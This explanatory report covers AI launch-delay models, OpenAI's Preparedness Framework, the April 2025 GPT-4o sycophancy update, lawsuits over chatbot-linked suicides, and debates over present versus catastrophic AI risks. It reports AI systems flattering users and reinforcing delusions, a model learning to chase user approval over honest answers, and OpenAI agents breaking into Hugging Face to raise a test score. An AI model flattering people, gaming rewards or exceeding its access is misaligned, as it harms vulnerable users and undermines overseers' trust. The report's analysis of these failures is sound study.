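In *Astronomical waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion about delay. He argued that every year without advanced technology wastes an enormous number of possible happy lives, because a much larger population could be living across the reachable universe. He still concluded that a utilitarian who counts those lives should put safety before speed because, as in Christiano's later argument, a delay loses far less of the future than extinction does.

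If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future, and so would justify a delay of nearly that length. In the worked example, where a 20% risk halves every five years, this assumption raises the best wait from 2.2 years to about 124.

Other dangers shorten this wait, because nuclear war, a pandemic or something else could end humanity during a long delay. The earlier formula still works if *m*₀ is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, instead of the yearly chance that a person dies, and *m*₁ is zero. If *m*₀ is one in 1,000, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 24 years, which is still more than ten times as long as when only present people count.

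So the two papers disagree mostly about whose welfare counts. The 2003 paper did say that utilitarians who take a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of its conclusion, and the 2026 paper shows how large that modification can be.

In Jones's model, a planner must launch AI now or never. If AI halves the death rate, a planner who gives more weight to the future accepts more risk, up to about 90%, because future generations would also live longer. But if waiting could bring the same cures at a lower risk, a planner who cared about future generations would wait.

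### Cures, consent and unequal stakes

Bostrom's short waits depend on superintelligence providing cures that nothing else provides first. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait in the worked example would be almost ten years instead of 2.2. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait would be about 20 years, because far fewer people would die waiting. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would favour a much longer delay, but he treats them as a variation on the main case. The models also have only two outcomes, a very long life or death, so a launch that left people alive but powerless would count as a success.

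The best launch date also varies by person. In the worked example, someone with ten years to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 42%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost five years. Bostrom expects the poor and the sick to gain from an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. This is a serious moral argument, but it depends on those people getting the cures, and many people in poor countries still die of treatable diseases.

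In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would refuse, whereas a heart patient decides only about his own operation. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying soon for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people want their children to outlive them and their country or culture to survive, and a count of years lived leaves most of that out. Bostrom considers love for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents to live. That argument doesn't address concern for generations not yet born.

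Häggström points out that in Bostrom's tables, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a risk of 95%. In the basic model this happens only when safety research would hardly reduce the risk, however long people waited. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the worked example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to 15%, so on those assumptions both estimates would also mean launching immediately.

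The best length of delay depends most on the speed of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure. A planner can still choose a wait without knowing this speed. In the example, if the risk is equally likely to halve every two years or every 20, the best fixed wait is about two years. A planner who could see how fast the risk was falling would do better, but researchers can't observe a risk of extinction directly, and their estimates of it differ widely.

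### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because real pauses can fail in ways the formulas leave out. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

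He prefers that the leading developer pause until a competitor catches up, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself. But it can last only as long as the lead, which is short.

In the worked example, the gain from waiting is small enough for such failures to cancel it. The best wait adds about 12 years to an average of 1,120, while a pause run so badly that the risk at launch was one percentage point higher than planned would subtract about 13. This objection is stronger for somebody who counts only present people. With a billion years at stake, the gain from waiting is so large that a pause could go fairly badly and still be worthwhile.

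### Whether decision-makers use these models

No laboratory or government seems to have said that it used one of these models to decide on a delay. Häggström writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares, and he names Amodei as someone it might encourage. But Amodei's public case for pacing doesn't use such a calculation. His remark about accepting 9% growth instead of 10% describes the same trade-off as Jones's model, but he doesn't estimate how much risk the slower growth would remove. American agencies do use the $10 million value of a life, but for rules on things like road safety and pollution.

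A company could at least use the formula to work out how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. On Bostrom's assumptions about death rates and cures, and with an initial risk of 20%, the two or three days that Lifland expects from Anthropic's delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.014 percentage points, or one chance in 7,000. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much its delay lowers the risk.

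## OpenAI's catastrophe tests and the harm its chatbot did to users

Laboratories decide whether to release a model mostly by testing it for particular dangerous abilities. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published new rules for such tests, aimed at harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people. Ten days later it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulses. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. The company withdrew the update within days.

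### How the framework works as a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

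Each danger has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may then release it only with adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing the model.

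A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached a level. It can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached High, staff describe the safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
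4. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

OpenAI therefore sets the levels, runs most of the tests and can overrule its own advisers. It may also relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change, remain stricter than the other company, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. As with NTIA's marginal-risk test, one company's careless release can lower the standard for later releases.

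In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, so its rule was to halt development of any such model until it had. It expected to revise the framework before a model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in cyber ability in September 2026.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's earlier trial version of the framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The company also thought that many of the risks needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where content came from. It instead addressed persuasion through its ban on political campaigning with its tools, its investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

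A danger must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI did not publish a score for persuasion on each, but a rough application to a flattering chatbot suggests why everyday harms stay off the list:

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | A chatbot that flatters users |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible route to severe harm | yes | yes for one user, less clearly for thousands |
| Measurable | yes | yes, but OpenAI had no launch test for it |
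| Severe | yes | only if injuries to separate users count together |
| Impossible with the tools of 2021 | yes, for a novice | partly, since flattery is old but its scale is new |
| Immediate or beyond remedy | yes | mostly no, since it builds up slowly and the company can withdraw the model |

The last criterion makes sense as a reason to apply the strictest checks to pathogens, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. But it is a poor reason for weak checks on chatbots, because repairing a chatbot, even within a day, does not help a user who has already died. OpenAI's definition also lacks the "single incident" condition in California's SB 53, so the company could have counted thousands of separate injuries together.

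Outside experts disagreed about the new version. Fortune (2025) reported praise for its clearer categories and criticism of the decision on persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

### The update that flattered users

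Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the April update made the model sycophantic.

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

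A simplified sum with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*:

total score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user approval

When *w* is 0.1, the honest reply scores 0.76 and the flattering reply scores 0.54. Raising *w* to 0.5 changes those scores to 0.60 and 0.70. The flattering reply scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.375, even if everybody at the company dislikes flattery.

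The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody explicitly reported flattery during hands-on testing. Some expert testers did say the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

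OpenAI launched the new version despite its testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the trial figures over the testers. A vague feeling is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little, but a delay would have done little harm here because users already had a working version.

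OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could reverse the release, which would not have been possible with open weights, but users who had acted on impulses the chatbot encouraged might not be able to reverse the consequences.

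### The Raine case and later lawsuits

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. He started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that summarised the complaint. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and even instructed him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI and reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people he loved.

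Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot explain what his parents allege. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, lawyers for some of the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o itself, launched in May 2024, for the cases that California later grouped together.

An order of 3 February, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), put the Raine case and others under common management. There were 12 cases at first and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Some also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

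One group of claims concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a court has allowed a separate federal suit over the deaths to proceed. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

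OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a family would have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the court treats ChatGPT as a service, the families will probably have to prove carelessness. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. The question was still open at the beginning of December.

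Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They allege that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people using the product, and that it rushed out releases without enough testing. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the same complaints cover both present harms and loss of control.

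### The number of people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users' conversations showed signs of a mental-health crisis or unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives percentages. The Australian Psychological Society put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million a week, which gives these numbers of people:

| Signs in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
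|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together to get a total. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have found help through it.

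The estimate is uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The method will also miss people, including those who describe their plans indirectly. But even if the true number is only 600,000, a 1% failure rate would mean that the chatbot answered 6,000 people badly in a week.

### Whether attention to catastrophe caused the gap

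OpenAI gives some support to the idea that it missed the flattery because it was concentrating on catastrophe. It admits that its review of ordinary behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. Testers worried about tone lacked the formal way to stop a launch that staff worried about weapons had.

However, OpenAI's testers had used the model and felt that something was wrong, and the company launched it anyway. Cancelling the weapons tests would not have changed that decision, so those tests do not meet the first section's criterion for a true trade-off. Keeping persuasion on the list might not have helped much either, because a persuasion test usually measures whether a model can change people's minds, whereas a flattering model agrees with what they already think.

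OpenAI's reliance on user approval explains more, because approval was both a reward in training and a measure in the trial before launch. The trial was therefore likely to favour the same fault that the training had produced. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and a user may like a flattering answer today but regret following it next month.

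Commercial pressure is hard to separate from this, since a company competing for users has good reason to care what they like. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the states suing it allege that it hurried. In its own account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor. Internal documents may come out in the lawsuits and show whether commercial pressure played a part.

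Some harms are also too rare to detect until very many people use a product. Suppose a habit of the chatbot sends one user in 100,000 into a crisis. A trial with 50,000 users would probably include no such case, while 500 million users would include about 5,000. Rarity is a good explanation for why a trial would miss these crises, but not for why it would miss the flattery, which OpenAI could see within two days of the full rollout.

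OpenAI adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance and had not made that research part of its launch tests. Its reliance on user approval is the best-supported cause of the April mistake. Its attention to catastrophe probably contributed only by leaving ordinary behaviour subject to weaker checks before launch.

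### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic divide the harms

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also reserve their strictest checks for severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. An ordinary flattering chatbot would probably not reach that level.

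Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in spring 2025, set levels for weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but thought this ability was too poorly understood to include. It dealt with everyday misuse through a separate usage policy, and tested for flattery when assessing whether a model behaved as intended.

The three companies mostly agreed on where to draw the main line but differed over manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice, which all three signed, has since narrowed that difference by requiring them always to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Separating the two kinds of test is reasonable, since an expert on pathogens has no special skill in judging how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. The separation leaves users worse off only if the tests of everyday behaviour cannot stop a launch.

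### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would block launches over deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when trial results looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

In September OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently, and it announced stronger protections for teenagers (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). In October, the month Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

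In May, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block its launch. Test scores for the version of GPT-5 released in August suggest that a model could still launch with serious weaknesses. On a set of difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that this version behaved as desired 27% of the time, against 92% for the October version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these scores don't show how often the model failed ordinary users.

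Outside clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists often differ about the right reply to someone in distress.

One of the newest lawsuits concerns events after these changes. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that his son asked ChatGPT in March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. Mathias died the next month. If the allegation is true, the new safeguards failed him, though one case is not enough to tell whether such failures have become rarer.

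### Flattery as a failure of training

Flattery does present harm when a chatbot supports a delusion or praises a dangerous plan. It also illustrates a problem behind one future risk, the loss of control over AI. Developers train a model by rewarding something they can measure, such as approval, and the model learns to produce that instead of what they wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but the company still trained a model that flattered users.

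The same mistake could be harder to see in a more capable system. An AI that writes security software might learn to produce code that looks safe to its supervisors, because that is what they reward. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to raise a test score, in a way nobody had wanted.

The episode is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of a much stronger system, because a chatbot can flatter users without any plan to deceive them, and OpenAI corrected this one in a few days. It is better evidence about testing, since the expert testers sensed a problem that the approval figures did not show. They sensed it because they could read and judge the answers themselves. Such judgments will become harder as models do work that testers cannot check.

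## Whether attention to far risks displaces work on present harms

OpenAI checked its models more strictly for help with pathogens than for flattery. Critics of the industry have argued for years that talk of catastrophe produces gaps of this kind. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made the point in their 2023 reply to the pause letter, and the journal *Nature* made it in an editorial the same year. Their complaint, the distraction argument, is a chain of three claims:

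1. Talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
2. Money, staff and legislation follow attention.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they would have got otherwise.

The third claim depends on what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe. Even if work on present harms is growing, the argument could still be right if that work would otherwise have grown faster.

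Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested a version of the argument in which warnings of extinction bring more investment in AI, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, let companies steer it towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for the future. They found little evidence that the warnings cause any of these effects. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about extinction. They also cite Newsom's deepfake laws and continued funding for AI ethics groups. This is good evidence against the view that governments have forgotten present harms, but it doesn't address the comparison in the third claim.

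Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Still, the paper concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might work to remove bias from training data, and on some views of existential risk, that work would do nothing to reduce it.

### What catastrophe headlines do to public concern

The first link has the best evidence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen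 within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

The catastrophe headlines worked as warnings. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
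|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the first result in the table meets that threshold, and it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, since the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

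The one result that suggests a distraction effect is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect on this one measure remains possible. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

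The experiments measured concern right after people had read a few headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage. People could also rate every danger highly, because a high score for one did not require a lower score for another. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

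### Which messages move people

A second study did force people to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

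Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups.

The middle of the ranking doesn't fit a simple preference for near harms over far risks. Weapons of mass destruction, a far risk, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mental health and inequality, both near harms, did worse. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental-health average, which shows how much the results can depend on wording when each theme has only three messages. People seem to respond to dangers they can picture, whether present or future.

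The test also recorded opinions about messages without requiring anyone to sign a petition or call a politician. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw politics as the remedy, since many considered retraining their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, want rules to prevent catastrophe and recommend campaigning for them by talking about jobs and children. If campaigners take that advice, fear of extinction will lead to more talk about present harms, as it already did when opponents of federal preemption appealed to child safety. The paper's search data also suggest that extinction warnings never held the public's attention for long. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported suicides linked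 to chatbots in August 2025.

Neither study can show what institutions do. The public ranks AI low among its problems, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that insiders largely determine policy on such issues. What matters may therefore be the attention of a few hundred officials, executives and funders, who have fixed budgets and were not in either sample. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise.

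### The Bletchley summit and the institute that followed

The clearest institutional case is Britain, which hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the event, named the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them as the two main subjects. It said that this focus was not meant to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but that those were best addressed through other international and domestic processes.

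Some critics thought the AI Safety Summit's choice of subject let companies avoid responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as calling "frontier model" a moving target that excludes existing models from governance. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for the prime minister, gave MPs a different account a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he says that the agenda included sessions on bias and discrimination, that unacceptable bias is a safety risk, and that he rejects the division between long-term and short-term risks.

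The summit did favour far risks, as its own guide says. Swoboda and colleagues reply that climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and nobody objects. This is a fair defence of a two-day meeting, as long as somebody is working on the other problems.

The AI Safety Institute was created partly out of fear of catastrophe, but at first it was also meant to study present harms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for testing, one of which, societal impacts, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

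The AI Safety Institute (February 2024) described a test in which a language model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. If a teenager liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. It usually suggested that the less affluent teenagers become historians. A company would have had little reason to publish this about its own product.

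The institute planned to move on from this work to the psychological effects of AI on users. By May it had published its first round of model tests, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not bias. With around 30 technical staff the institute could not test everything, so these subjects do seem to have competed for staff time. Bias received much less attention than it would have from a body of the same size devoted to present harms, but without the worry about catastrophe there might have been no body of that size and no career test.

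### The change of name and remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim fits the tests of May 2024, but it does not fit the founding document or the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

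The same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms with identifiable victims. So the institute dropped one present harm and took up others. Its new priorities all concern crime or national security, whether the damage is present or future.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such risks. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the turn towards defence and warned that security flaws in frontier models can endanger national security.

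### Who took up the work on bias

Ten days later Kyle (2025) answered Birtwistle's question in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Both are useful, but as he described them, neither tests new frontier models for bias. The institute was well placed to do so because leading companies had agreed to let governments test models before release.

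The department had also just broken up its main team for such questions, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced on 22 January that other teams would absorb its work. The unit, founded in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. In another ministerial answer, *Innovation*, Murray (2025) said that the unit's main areas of work continued across the department.

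In May 2026 the department moved staff from ethics guidance to speed up the replacement of old computer systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). That change had nothing to do with extinction risk. The government then abolished the department and divided its duties among others, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reported. Some of the work on bias may survive in one of them, but no body seems to have taken over the testing that the institute gave up.

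### Politics as the better explanation

In his letter, Kyle says the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he does not compare the harm from bias with that from biological weapons, or say how many staff the change would free. His appeal to public opinion is also doubtful, given how seriously people in the Zurich experiments took immediate harms, although nobody asked them what a testing institute should do.

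The timing suggests that Britain also wanted to avoid offending the Trump administration. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had attacked "hand-wringing about safety". Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle struck "a very similar note" to the American position. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, explains that many Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and that the administration objects to "ideological bias" in AI. The British announcement dropped bias and freedom of speech, the two subjects most likely to annoy Washington.

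No document proves that this was the motive, and Britain had its own reasons. The press release presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth and also announced an agreement with Anthropic. American politics in 2025 also cannot explain why bias was missing from the tests of May 2024. Politics is a good explanation for the public renunciation, but the earlier omission was probably due to a shortage of staff.

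Events since then weaken the distraction argument. If present harms and future risks mainly competed with each other, present harms should have gained attention when governments stopped talking about catastrophe. Instead, both lost ground in 2025. Kraus notes that the G7's statement on AI that summer never used the word "safety" and mentioned neither deepfake fraud nor AI-aided biological threats. Europe also postponed its rules on hiring software to support competitiveness, not to protect against catastrophe. In these cases, the competition for politicians' attention came from economic growth.

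### What companies and universities publish

Displacement might also appear in research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. By the end of the period, research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

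They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The counts below divide each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, and the percentages are based on totals of 3,578 university and 1,527 company papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
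|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If companies had matched the universities' overall share, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67, a modest shortfall of about 26 in just over five years. None of either group's papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the subject of the lawsuits against OpenAI.

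Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Their data can't separate the two, but the table fits commercial incentives better. False answers and coding errors, which customers complain about, made up twice as large a share of companies' research as of universities'. Misinformation, whose victims are often not customers, made up about a third as large a share. Fear of extinction would not produce that pattern. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because research on harm from their own products could be used as evidence in court.

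The study has larger limits as a test of whether attention to far risks displaces work on present harms. Alignment research includes making a chatbot helpful and polite, so a paper on alignment is not necessarily about a far risk. An OpenAI model sorted the papers and could put each in only one category. The researchers also left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, and could not see unpublished work. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words. The 4% figure covers the whole period, so the evidence for a decline comes from the yearly counts by category.

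As a remedy, they propose giving outside researchers protected access to records of how people use AI systems and how those systems respond. This would make it easier to study flattery or bias, whichever cause is right, without taking any researchers away from work on catastrophe.

### The opposite complaint

People worried about catastrophe say that attention to present harms crowds out their own subject. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, disagrees with critics who want to push existential risk aside in favour of immediate dangers. The editorial had called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, which asks for less discussion of that risk as well as more discussion of present harms. Kraus fears that governments which neglect severe risks now will have to improvise later, without the institutions or trust that a quick response would need.

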